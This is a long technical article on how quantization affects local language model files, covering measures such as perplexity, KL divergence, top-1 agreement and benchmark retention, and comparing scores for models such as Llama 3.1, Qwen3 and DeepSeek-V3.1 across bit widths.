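Publishers have no obligation to correct their files. On its *Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct-GGUF* page, LM Studio disclaims any guarantee that the model is accurate or secure, or "that any errors will be corrected".

Active publishers correct their files, and sometimes they have to replace ones that worked when they were made. In December 2024, bartowski warned in *Old mixtral model quants may be broken!* that a change to llama.cpp had broken support for some older copies of Mixtral, an early mixture-of-experts model, and offered to remake any that people reported. TheBloke had been inactive for ten months by then, so users of that account's files had to rely on someone else for replacements.

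When a publisher replaces a file, people who have already downloaded the old version get no notice, and programs that fetch the file by name fail if the publisher has renamed or deleted it. After Unsloth changed its Qwen3.8-27B repository, users asked why certain files were gone, and one reported that the new IQ2_XXS version performed worse than the old one. Anyone who will need the same model later should keep the file or record the exact revision, because the same name may lead to different weights.

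## How the loss is measured

Testers measure the effect of quantization by comparing the quantized copy's predictions with the baseline model's, token by token, or by giving both models the same test and comparing their scores. Comparing predictions takes less compute, but test scores are closer to what users care about.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an existing text. At each position, the tester records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens,

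perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(next token))

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/6 would have a perplexity of 6. *Perplexity*, the guide to llama.cpp's measuring tool, lists a perplexity of 6.23 for the 16-bit Llama 3 8B on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, and 6.41 for a Q4_K_M copy.

Perplexity can stay the same while a model's predictions change, because higher probabilities on some correct tokens can offset lower ones on others. Suppose the baseline gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the copy gives both 0.4. The product is 0.16 either way, so the perplexity is the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that quantization changed the log probabilities on Wikipedia text much like symmetric random noise, which leaves perplexity unchanged.

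Perplexity is also a poor way to compare different models. Their tokenizers may split the text differently, and fine-tuned models often have higher perplexity even when people prefer their answers.

### KL divergence

KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, including those that don't come next. If p is the baseline's probability for a token and q is the copy's,

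KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here is an invented case with only three possible tokens:

| Next token | Baseline (p) | Copy (q) | p × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.109 |
| cat | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| horse | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.040 |

The divergence is 0.040, and it would be zero if the two columns of probabilities were identical. If the next word in the text is "cat", perplexity does not change, because both models gave that word a probability of 0.3.

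Testers usually report the average over all positions, which can hide rare but large changes. For example, Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* reports an average of 0.019 for one Q4_K_M file, but values above 0.55 for one token in a thousand.

The measured loss also depends on the test text. In *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, the independent tester localbench explains that the usual values of 0.01 to 0.03 for Q4_K_M come from tests on short Wikipedia passages. localbench gets higher values on about 250,000 tokens of code, chats, tool calls, non-Latin scripts and long documents.

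Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined how far KL divergence scores can be compared, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. Of two copies of the same model tested on the same text, the one with the lower KL divergence almost always changed fewer of the model's top choices. Across different models and texts, KL divergence ranked pairs of copies in the wrong order in 11% of cases.

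Felicio also found that the number of changed top choices grows roughly with the square root of the divergence. Halving the divergence therefore removes only about 30% of the changes, so an advertised "50% lower KL" overstates the improvement.

Measurement error can distort very small divergences. llama.cpp saves the baseline's predictions in a compressed form, which alone produces a divergence of 0.00055 when the 16-bit Llama 3 8B is compared with itself. The Q8_0 copy's figure is only 0.00136, so much of it may come from the measurement. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that, in a test of 8-bit quantization, the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, gave negative averages for 24 of a model's 28 layers at 16-bit precision, although a true divergence cannot be negative.

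### Top-1 agreement

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the copy and the baseline have the same most likely next token:

top-1 agreement = matching positions / all positions

llama.cpp gives all three measures for Llama 3 8B, here for copies made without an importance matrix:

| Format | Perplexity (baseline 6.23) | KL divergence | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 6.23 | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
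| Q6_K | 6.25 | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 6.41 | 0.031 | 91.9% |
| Q2_K | 9.75 | 0.445 | 71.1% |

Even a conversion between the two common 16-bit formats gave 99.74% rather than 100%.

An agreement of 80% does not mean that a copy has 80% of the original's ability. Many disagreements occur where the original gave two tokens nearly equal probability. If it gives "big" 0.41 and "large" 0.39, and the copy reverses those numbers, the top choice changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.001 and the sentence is just as good. But a single wrong digit can ruin a long calculation. Even a much weaker model would score above zero, because it would agree with the original on easy tokens such as the end of a long word.

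Felicio gives an example from pruning, a kind of compression that sets some weights to zero. Two pruned copies of Gemma 3 4B had about the same KL divergence and nearly the same number of changed top choices on math problems, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

Unsloth often calls this measure "top-1% accuracy", which makes it easy to mistake for a task success rate. Its 1-bit version of Kimi-K3 has a top-1 figure of about 78.9%, but that figure alone doesn't show how many tasks the model will still complete.

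### Agreement over many tokens

KL divergence and top-1 agreement normally use a fixed text, so an early disagreement can't affect what follows. In real use, a model continues from its own words. Unsloth's Divergence-300 test allows for this by having the baseline and the copy each write 32 tokens in response to 300 prompts, always choosing the most likely token. The simplest score for such a test is

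agreement = matching tokens / (300 × 32)

Small per-token differences add up quickly. If a copy had a 97.7% chance of matching each token, independently of the others, it would reproduce all 32 tokens in 47% of cases. At 91.9%, it would do so in 7%. Real disagreements tend to cluster, so these figures are only rough guides.

The test measures how soon two outputs diverge, but not whether the new one is worse. A harmless change of wording at the third token can make nearly everything after it count as a mismatch. The test's 32 tokens are about two sentences, too few to show whether a coding agent finishes its task.

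### Task scores and retention

Benchmarks test the model's ability directly, by counting correct answers. Retention expresses the result relative to the baseline:

retention = copy's score / baseline's score

On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems, Kurt's 16-bit Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.63%. The smallest 3-bit copy scored 68.31%, retaining 88% of the 16-bit score.

On multiple-choice tests, retention can overstate how much ability a copy has kept. Kurt's baseline scored 63.5% on MMLU, where each question has four options. A copy that guessed at random would still score about 25%, a retention of 39%. Retention can also understate a large change when the baseline score is very high. If the score falls from 98% to 96%, retention is 98%, but the copy makes twice as many mistakes as the baseline.

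### Answers that flip

A copy can score the same as the baseline and still answer many questions differently. Dutta and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, compared six quantization schemes with their 16-bit baselines on seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one 8-bit scheme caused almost no flips.

Rounding errors fix nearly as many answers as they break because a model is usually less confident in its wrong answers, which makes them easier for a small disturbance to change. When Dutta and colleagues quantized the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 4 bits with one common method, 5.0% of its correct MMLU answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones changed.

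Suppose such a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. It then loses 30 correct answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 become correct, it gains 18. The score falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. In practice, more than a third tend to become correct, which makes the drop in score even smaller.

Every flip matters to someone who wants the copy to behave exactly like the original, but someone who only wants correct answers can ignore flips that leave accuracy unchanged. Dutta and colleagues argue that even these flips are a warning sign, because copies with more flips also did worse in open-ended conversations judged by GPT-4.

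### How much a score varies by chance

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, so its score has a margin of error. For a score p on N questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). For Kurt's baseline on GSM8K, that gives

√(0.776 × 0.224 / 1,319) ≈ 0.0115, or 1.15 points

A copy that scores 77.41% solved three fewer problems than the baseline, which scores 77.63%. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 1.15 ≈ 1.6 points, about seven times the observed gap of 0.22. The result doesn't show that the models differ, or prove that they are equal.

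Tests with fewer questions give less precise scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 percentage points for a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

The baseline and the copy normally take the same test, however, so a tester can compare them question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this. Problems that both models solve, or both fail, then add no noise to the difference. If gains and losses nearly balance, the standard error of the difference is about

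√(share of flipped answers / N)

Comparing the original model and its quantized copy problem by problem reduces the standard error of the difference in their scores. If 5% of GSM8K answers flip between right and wrong, the standard error is 0.6 points instead of 1.6. The advantage shrinks as flips increase. Dutta and colleagues found flips on 12% to 30% of GSM8K answers with two common quantization schemes, which would give standard errors of 1.0 to 1.5 points.

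Suppose a copy fails 30 problems that the baseline solved and solves 10 that the baseline failed. Its score drops by 1.5 points, which is less than one standard error in the unpaired comparison. But if rounding were equally likely to help or hurt on each of these 40 problems, the copy would fail 30 or more of them only about once in 900 tries. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses this calculation, an exact McNemar test, to detect losses in Llama 3.1 8B that are too small to confirm from the overall scores.

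Testers can reduce the noise further by having each model answer every question several times and averaging the results. This is especially useful for models that write out long reasoning, because their scores can vary by up to 9% even when an optimization is lossless.

### Can the cheaper measures replace benchmarks?

In *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues benchmarked 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a coding model from Mistral. Across each full group, copies with higher KL divergence tended to score worse, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86 (−1 would mean that scores always fell as divergence rose). Among the copies closest to the baseline, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, too weak to distinguish from chance. Perplexity and top-1 agreement were no better at predicting scores.

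KL divergence predicted how many answers would flip, but it barely predicted whether the flips would help or hurt. When only one of two copies solved a programming problem, it was the copy with the lower divergence on that problem in less than half of these cases.

The groups of good copies had only 16 to 22 files each, and any correlation weakens when all the scores are close together. Nikolić and colleagues also work mainly at ByteShape, a company that publishes quantized files. One of its own files had a KL divergence slightly above their cutoff for the near-baseline Qwen group, so the company benefits if people stop ranking good files by that measure. Still, the results support using KL divergence to reject damaged files and benchmarks to choose among the rest.

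Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested seven models with about 8 billion parameters each, using GGUF files from Qwen and three community quantizers. They measured the change in cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on the correct answers to 512 questions from each of five benchmarks. These are some of their results:

| Format | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Qwen3 8B Base, MMLU |
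|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 0.0002 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 0.0044 |
| Q6_K | 0.0049 | 0.0102 | 0.0036 | 0.0087 |
| Q5_K_M | 0.0045 | 0.0296 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 |
| Q4_K_M | 0.0356 | 0.0842 | 0.0211 | 0.0754 |
| Q3_K_M | 0.0808 | 0.1675 | 0.0502 | 0.0274 |
| Q2_K | 0.3658 | 1.1405 | 0.1630 | 0.4521 |

A change of 0.0356 corresponds to a 3.6% change in perplexity. At Q2_K on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, perplexity changed by a factor of about three. The changes generally grow as the number of bits falls, with a jump at 2 bits, but Qwen's 3-bit file changes less than its 4-bit and 5-bit files. This doesn't mean the 3-bit file is better, because gains and losses cancel in this measure too.

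PRISM is a quicker way to rank copies. It runs the same text through the original model and the copy, then compares the vectors that reach the output tensors, and the output tensors themselves, to compute an upper limit on the change in cross-entropy. This limit is extremely loose. For Llama's Q4_K_M file on MMLU, it is 98, while the actual change is 0.0356.

The limits still rank copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in roughly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.875. On Llama, a version of the method that used only eight text sequences per benchmark reached 0.93, compared with 0.80 for measuring the change directly on the same sequences.

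The ranking failed for the chat version of Qwen3 8B on GSM8K, where the average change was only 0.0036 and noise hid the differences. Lin and Sun call PRISM "not a substitute for evaluation".

### Publishers that test their own files

Many comparisons of quantized files come from the people who publish the files. They choose the test text, the measure and the rival files, and they may have tuned their own files on similar text. Unsloth reasonably argues that perplexity and KL divergence can mislead, though the argument also suits Unsloth. It cites a test in which its 2-bit file beat a larger 3-bit file from another publisher, AesSedai, on coding and knowledge questions, although both measures favored AesSedai's file.

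Such tests are still useful when they include the full numbers. Unsloth advertises its Qwen3.5 files as the best at nearly every size, but its own table lists a file from AesSedai that is both smaller than one of Unsloth's (24.45 GB against 26.56 GB) and closer to the original, with an average KL divergence of 0.0058 against 0.0065. In *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, bartowski writes that a closer copy isn't strictly better, "just more similar".

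### Errors that look like quantization loss

A low score can come from the test setup. Nikolić and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 did badly on MMLU because it began explaining its reasoning when the prompt asked for only a letter. The scoring program often couldn't find an answer and marked the response wrong, even when the model seemed to know the right one. The 16-bit model had the same problem, but a tester who ran only a 4-bit copy and compared its score with one published elsewhere could easily have blamed the rounding.

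Faulty chat templates cause similar confusion. Unsloth found one in Qwen3.5 that disrupted tool calls in every publisher's files, whatever their precision. localbench uses the developer's official template for the baseline and every copy, which makes the comparison fair but prevents the test from detecting a broken template inside a file.

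## Benchmark scores at 8, 4, 3 and fewer bits

On standard benchmarks, 8-bit copies score about the same as the original model. Well-made 4-bit copies usually lose one or two percent of the score, and small models lose more. Losses become obvious at around 3 bits per weight. Near 2 bits, many copies are useless, although large models and copies in better formats remain usable at fewer bits than others.

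### Thirteen versions of one model

Kurt's study has the most direct evidence about ordinary GGUF files. Its thirteen compressed versions all came from the same 16-bit file of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and differed only in preset. Kurt ran five tests on each version: GSM8K (school math), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending to a short passage), IFEval (following explicit instructions), MMLU (exam knowledge) and TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions). The table shows nine of the fourteen files, including the original.

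| Format | File size | Average of five tests | Retention | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.1 GB | 69.47 | 100% | 77.63 | 63.50 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 GB | 69.41 | 99.9% | 77.48 | 63.43 |
| Q6_K | 6.6 GB | 69.23 | 99.7% | 78.17 | 63.17 |
| Q5_0 | 5.6 GB | 69.92 | 100.6% | 79.08 | 63.18 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 GB | 69.15 | 99.5% | 77.41 | 62.43 |
| Q4_0 | 4.7 GB | 67.98 | 97.9% | 75.66 | 62.20 |
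| Q3_K_L | 4.3 GB | 68.78 | 99.0% | 74.07 | 62.31 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 GB | 68.07 | 98.0% | 73.16 | 62.01 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.7 GB | 65.49 | 94.3% | 68.31 | 59.31 |

Combining the standard errors of the five tests gives a standard error of about 0.55 points for each average, and about 0.8 for the difference between two versions if their errors are independent. Eight of the ten versions at 4 bits or more score within half a point of the original, a difference too small for these tests to detect. Kurt recommends Q5_0 over the larger Q6_K and Q8_0 files because it has the highest average, but its lead is smaller than the margin of error and its perplexity is slightly worse than that of the larger files.

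The average score at Q3_K_S is 4.0 points below the original's. That loss is five times the standard error, so it is not just noise. The math score falls the most, by 9.3 points, while the HellaSwag score falls by only 0.6.

The "3-bit" files also average more than 3 bits per weight (4.0 for Q3_K_M and 3.6 for Q3_K_S), so these results don't show what happens at a true 3 bits. Kurt's conversion command included no importance matrix, and publishers who use one may get better results from the same presets.

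The choice of format can matter as much as the number of bits. Q4_0, the oldest 4-bit format, scored no better than Q3_K_M, although its file is 16% larger. Q4_K_S is almost the same size as Q4_0 and averaged 69.17, which is 1.2 points higher.

Rounding clearly changed how the model laid out its answers, even where it barely changed the math, but this result gets little attention in the study. The testing program marks GSM8K in two ways. Lenient marking, which the table uses, looks for the final number anywhere in the response, while strict marking accepts an answer only in the expected layout. Under strict marking, the original scored 24.6%, Q4_K_M 14.5%, Q3_K_M 9.9% and Q5_0 37.7%. These gaps are many times the standard error. The effect doesn't follow the number of bits, and retention was 59% for Q4_K_M and 153% for Q5_0. A person reading the answers might not notice the change in layout,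 but it would affect a program that looks for the answer in a fixed place.

### Larger Llama models

*"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 500,000 evaluations of all three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. It covers formats for GPU servers rather than GGUF. The 8-bit formats round the activations as well as the weights, which makes them a harder test than a Q8_0 file. The 4-bit format rounds only the weights, using GPTQ with one scale for every 128 weights.

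The two test suites come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The first includes MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. The second is harder, and its scores exclude what a model could earn by guessing, so guessing can't inflate the retention figures. The table shows retention, and its 8-bit results are for the floating-point version of that format.

| Model | First suite, 8-bit | First suite, 4-bit | Second suite, 8-bit | Second suite, 4-bit |
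|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.3% | 98.7% | 101.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.7% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100.1% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The 8-bit copies score the same as the originals, within measurement noise. The 4-bit copies score slightly lower, with a larger drop on the harder suite. The 8B model's low figure on that suite reflects a drop of only 1.1 points, from 27.6 to 26.5.

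Kurtić and colleagues also tested the models on tasks closer to ordinary use. On Arena-Hard, where another model judges the answers to 500 difficult prompts, 4-bit rounding lowered the win rate from 25.8% to 24.0% for the 8B model and from 67.4% to 66.5% for the 405B model. The confidence intervals overlap in every case. On HumanEval's programming problems, the 4-bit 70B model did slightly better than the original, while the 4-bit 8B and 405B models did slightly worse than theirs.

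The care taken in converting a model can matter more than these small losses. The original 8B model scored 67.3% on HumanEval, its 4-bit GPTQ copy 67.1%, and its 4-bit AWQ copy 63.0%. Kurtić and colleagues attribute GPTQ's higher score to a better way of setting the scales and better calibration text. One of them, Dan Alistarh, co-invented GPTQ, so the comparison isn't neutral, but they also found AWQ marginally ahead on the leaderboard tests.

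In earlier tests, an 8-bit integer version of the 405B model scored 10 points lower than the floating-point version on the second suite. A retest with better tuning reduced the gap to 0.7 points. A low score for one quantized copy therefore doesn't show that the model needs more bits.

### Tests of a 2026 model

The Llama 3.1 models date from 2024, and people now use local models for harder work, such as long programming tasks. Independent testers have mostly measured how far copies of newer models diverge from the originals. For example, *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) ranked 87 files from seven publishers by KL divergence.

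In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał measured task scores instead, and spent about $3,000 on rented GPUs to do so. The tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), IFBench (following instructions) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks for an agent). Migdał first reproduced Qwen's published scores for the 16-bit model, which makes a faulty test setup less likely.

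The 17 GB Q4_K_M file matched the 55 GB original on all three tests. Unsloth's UD-Q2_K_XL, a "2-bit" file of 10.7 GB, matched the original on IFBench but scored slightly lower on GPQA Diamond and clearly lower on Terminal-Bench. Migdał puts its Terminal-Bench result at about the level of the large commercial models Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. On tasks that both versions solved, the 2-bit file took about as many turns as the original but wrote about a quarter more tokens, which cancels part of its speed advantage.

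Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so a score near 70% has a standard error of almost 5 points, and the test could miss a loss of a few points in the 4-bit file. Unsloth replaced most of the tested files on August 19, so nobody can rerun the tests on the originals.

A different 4-bit copy of the same model did worse on competition math. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B W4A16 AWQ GPTQ*, the page for a version aimed at GPU servers, reports a fall from 95.0% to 90.8% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 93.3% to 85.0% on the 2025 one. Each model answered each year's 30 problems four times, so out of 120 answers the copy got 5 fewer right on the 2024 set and 10 fewer on the 2025 set. Sampling noise could explain part of the gap, since the page gives a standard error of about 4 points for each score. The page attributes the gap to quantization because both models ran under identical settings, but identical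 settings don't remove noise. The copy scored lower in both years, so some real loss is likely, but its size is uncertain.

Bit-width labels are least informative for models that developers publish with most weights already at 4 bits. Unsloth's "lossless" 8-bit file of DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 takes 162 GB of memory, and its 4-bit file takes only 7 GB (4%) less. Migdał gives the model's size as 284 billion parameters, so the 8-bit file averages about 4.6 bits per weight.

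### From 4 bits down to 2

Most task scores for models below 4 bits come from companies that publish the quantized files. Unsloth's scores for DeepSeek-V3.1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, are among the most detailed. They are from Aider Polyglot, a test in which a model edits code to solve programming exercises and gets a second try if the first fails. David Sluys, a volunteer who regularly runs this test, did most of the testing. He ran each file about three times and took the median score.

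DeepSeek-V3.1 can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. These are the scores for direct answers:

| Unsloth's file | Size | Bits per weight | Score | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 671 GB | 8.0 | 71.6% | 100% |
| Q5_K_XL ("5-bit") | 484 GB | 5.8 | 70.7% | 99% |
| Q4_K_XL ("4-bit") | 387 GB | 4.6 | 69.7% | 97% |
| Q3_K_XL ("3-bit") | 300 GB | 3.6 | 68.4% | 96% |
| Q2_K_XL ("2-bit") | 255 GB | 3.0 | 65.8% | 92% |
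| IQ2_XXS | 225 GB | 2.7 | 61.2% | 85% |
| IQ1_M ("1-bit") | 206 GB | 2.5 | 55.7% | 78% |
| TQ1_0 | 170 GB | 2.0 | 50.7% | 71% |

Scores fall faster as the files shrink. The score drops 3.2 points between 8.0 and 3.6 bits per weight, and another 12.7 points between 3.6 and 2.5. The file Unsloth advertises as "1-bit" has 2.5 bits per weight and is 69% smaller than the original, not 75% as advertised.

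With written-out reasoning, the 3-bit file scored 75.6% and the original 76.1%. The 2-bit and 1-bit files scored 66.7% and 57.8%. The 3-bit result looks lossless, but such claims depend on the baseline. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V3.1 BF16* gives DeepSeek's own Aider scores as 76.3% with reasoning and 68.4% without. Against a baseline of 68.4%, the 3-bit file would retain 100% of the original's score on direct answers instead of 96%. The test has 225 exercises, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points, and either retention figure could be right.

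Other publishers' files of similar size mostly scored 2 to 3 points below Unsloth's. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but nearly all favor Unsloth. A test of another large model agrees with the 4-bit result. In July 2025, Hugging Face user Fernanda24 ran Unsloth's 4-bit copy of the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. It solved 137 of the 225 exercises, about two fewer than the 16-bit score implies.

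Dense models follow a similar curve. On MMLU, Unsloth's copies of Gemma 3 27B scored as follows, against 71.5% for the original:

| File | Bits per weight | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 71.2% |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 70.7% |
| Q2_K_XL | 3.2 | 68.7% |
| IQ2_M | 2.9 | 66.5% |
| IQ2_XXS | 2.3 | 59.2% |
| IQ1_S | 1.9 | 41.9% |

After allowing for guesses, the smallest file has lost well over half of the original's score.

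Retention at these sizes also depends heavily on how hard the test is. A Hugging Face page for Mach-1 Small, a competing compressed model, gives results for Unsloth's Q2_K_XL version of Gemma 4 on twelve benchmarks. The copy kept 97% of the original's score on GSM8K and on a version of MMLU, but only about 67% on the AIME competitions and 73% on a test of customer-service agents. The average was 85.6%, so testing only on the easier benchmarks would overstate how much the copy retained.

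The same page lists Ternary Bonsai 27B at 93.6%, close to the 95% that Prism ML reports for its own model. The page's publisher has a rival product and so no reason to inflate Bonsai's score, which makes the agreement evidence for Prism ML's figure. The page doesn't show that Bonsai's method is better than Unsloth's, because the two started from different models.

### Scores at 1 bit

Unsloth's smallest file of Qwen3.8-27B takes 6.2 GB, or about 1.8 bits per weight. Its top prediction for the next token matches the original model's around 72% of the time (top-1 agreement). Despite this, it scored around the level of random guessing when Migdał tested it on GPQA Diamond, as did a slightly larger 1-bit file. More reasoning lowered both scores, because the models more often used up their token limit and returned an empty answer.

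In the 32-token comparison of Unsloth's Divergence-300 test, agreement falls from around 25% for UD-Q2_K_XL to under 10% for UD-IQ2_S, the next file down. Unsloth says heavily quantized versions keep only general knowledge and recommends them at most for very short factual questions.

Kim's 2.0-bit NariQ file of the same model avoided this collapse, though it is only 0.6 GB larger. It solved three-quarters as many long programming tasks as the original model.

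Larger model size probably helps too. Unsloth's 1-bit Kimi-K3 has 78.9% top-1 agreement, only a little above that of the Qwen files that failed, but it may perform better than they did because Kimi-K3 is a far larger model. This can't be confirmed without task scores.

Unsloth does give task scores for two other recent models. Its November 1-bit files of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 69.5% and 68.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These scores rule out a collapse in capability, but Unsloth doesn't list the original models' scores beside them. It reports 82.7% on the same test for the older DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. If that model's successor is at least as good and the setups were comparable, the 1-bit DeepSeek file keeps at most 84% of the original's score.

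### Why large models lose less

*An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared six sizes of Qwen3, all converted in the same way. The table shows each model's MMLU scores at 16 bits and at 4 bits with GPTQ. The last column is the ratio of the two scores after subtracting from each the 25 points that guessing would earn.

| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit | Points lost | Score above chance that remains |
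|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 47.1 | 44.0 | 3.1 | 86% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.0 | 55.7 | 4.3 | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.7 | 67.6 | 2.1 | 95% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.7 | 73.4 | 1.3 | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.5 | 77.4 | 1.1 | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.2 | 80.6 | 0.6 | 99% |

At 8 bits, no model lost more than 0.1 points with this method.

Kurtić and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that DeepSeek had trained to reason by imitating its larger R1 model. At 4 bits, the versions based on Qwen kept 93.5% of their score at 1.5 billion parameters, 98.3% at 7 billion, 99.0% at 14 billion and 99.5% at 32 billion, but the 70-billion-parameter version based on Llama kept only 98.3%.

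The common explanation, that rounding errors average out over more weights, is incomplete. Each output of a layer is a sum, and independent rounding errors in a sum of n terms add up to something proportional to √n. If the weights had no particular relation to their inputs, the useful part of the sum would also grow as √n, and a wide layer would have the same relative error as a narrow one. A wide layer has a lower relative error only to the extent that training has matched the weights to the inputs, so that the useful part grows faster than the errors.

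Large models probably also lose less on MMLU because they are more confident. Rounding mostly changes low-confidence answers, and a stronger model gives fewer of those on MMLU. If this is right, a large model should lose more on tests that are difficult for it. The results for Gemma 4 fit this, with much larger losses on AIME than on school math. However, AIME solutions are also much longer, so errors have more chances to build up.

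### Does more training make a model more fragile?

Zheng and colleagues suspect that thorough training makes models harder to compress. A lightly trained model has redundancy, so rounding can damage some weights with little effect. Further training may use that spare capacity to store information in finer differences between weights, which rounding removes first.

Small models would then be at a double disadvantage, because developers often train them on about as much text as the large models in the same family, which means far more training per weight. Some of the apparent effect of size could therefore be an effect of training.

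Zheng and colleagues' evidence is weaker than it looks. They compare Qwen3 8B with the older Llama 3 8B, both quantized to 3 bits using AWQ with one scale per 128 weights. On web text, Llama's perplexity rose 26%, from 9.2 to 11.6, and Qwen's rose 129%, from 10.4 to 23.8.

Another table in the paper gives a perplexity of only 14.4 for the same Qwen model at 3 bits, using a coarser version of AWQ that doesn't divide the weights into groups of 128. Smaller groups should make rounding more accurate, and they did with GPTQ at 4 bits. But with AWQ at 3 bits, the grouped results were much worse at every model size. Either something went wrong in the grouped AWQ runs or the results ended up in the wrong table. With a score of 14.4, Qwen's perplexity rises by 38%, which is still more than Llama's but not dramatically so.

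The same problem affects another finding by Zheng and colleagues. They report that a method using about 1 bit per weight beat 3-bit AWQ on the 32-billion-parameter model, scoring 57.5 on MMLU against 54.9, but the coarser version of 3-bit AWQ scored 70.0.

Even without this problem, comparing Qwen3 with Llama 3 can't isolate the effect of training length, because they also differ in their data and design. The fairest comparison is between checkpoints from different stages of one model's training. The idea is plausible but far from established on the evidence from these two families.

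### A large model at 2 bits or a small one at 8?

A user with a fixed amount of memory can fit a large model at low precision or a smaller one at high precision, and the scores above allow some direct comparisons between the two. The first four rows use MMLU and the last two use Aider Polyglot. Scores marked "about" are the smaller model's unquantized scores, used on the assumption that it would lose nothing at 7 or 8 bits.

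| Larger model | Score | Smaller model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B at 4 bits, 7 GB | 77.4 | Qwen3 8B at 8 bits, 8 GB | 74.7 |
| Qwen3 32B at 2 bits, 8 GB | 28.1 | Qwen3 8B at 8 bits, 8 GB | 74.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B at 3.2 bits, 10.7 GB | 68.7 | Gemma 3 12B at 8 bits, 12.8 GB | about 67.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B at 2.3 bits, 7.8 GB | 59.2 | Gemma 3 12B at 4 bits, 8.1 GB | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 at 3.0 bits, 255 GB | 65.8 | Qwen3 235B at 8.5 bits, 250 GB | about 59.6 |
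| DeepSeek-V3.1 at 2.5 bits, 206 GB | 55.7 | Qwen3 235B at 7 bits, 206 GB | about 59.6 |

The larger model scores higher than the smaller one when it is quantized to 3 or more bits per weight, and lower at 2.5 or fewer. In the Gemma and DeepSeek files, the two score the same somewhere between 2.5 and 3 bits. A larger model labeled "2-bit" can therefore beat a smaller one at 8 bits, but partly because its file actually has about 3 bits per weight.

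Some of these comparisons are rougher than others. The 2-bit Qwen3 32B copy was made with plain GPTQ, which does badly at 2 bits, and a copy made with a better method would surely score above 28.1. The sizes for the Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B models leave out the quantization scales. The 4-bit Gemma 3 12B is Google's version with quantization-aware training. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B come from different developers, so part of the gap between them is not due to size.

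MMLU also favors heavily compressed copies, because its answers are short and it mostly tests knowledge. Someone who wants an agent for long tasks would probably be better off switching to the smaller model sooner than the table suggests. For general questions, a user with 8 GB free would do better with Gemma 3 12B at 4 bits, and one with 11 GB could use the 27B model.

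## Which abilities and safeguards change most

An average over several benchmarks can hide a large loss on one of them. Quantization hurts competition math, searches through very long texts and long chains of tool calls more than it hurts school math or exam questions. It can also make a model refuse harmful requests more or less often, and it can bring back knowledge that someone had tried to remove. Most of these effects appear at 4 bits or fewer, and 8-bit copies rarely show them.

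### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, often thousands of tokens of it, before they answer, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested seven such models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. These are its scores when quantized with AWQ:

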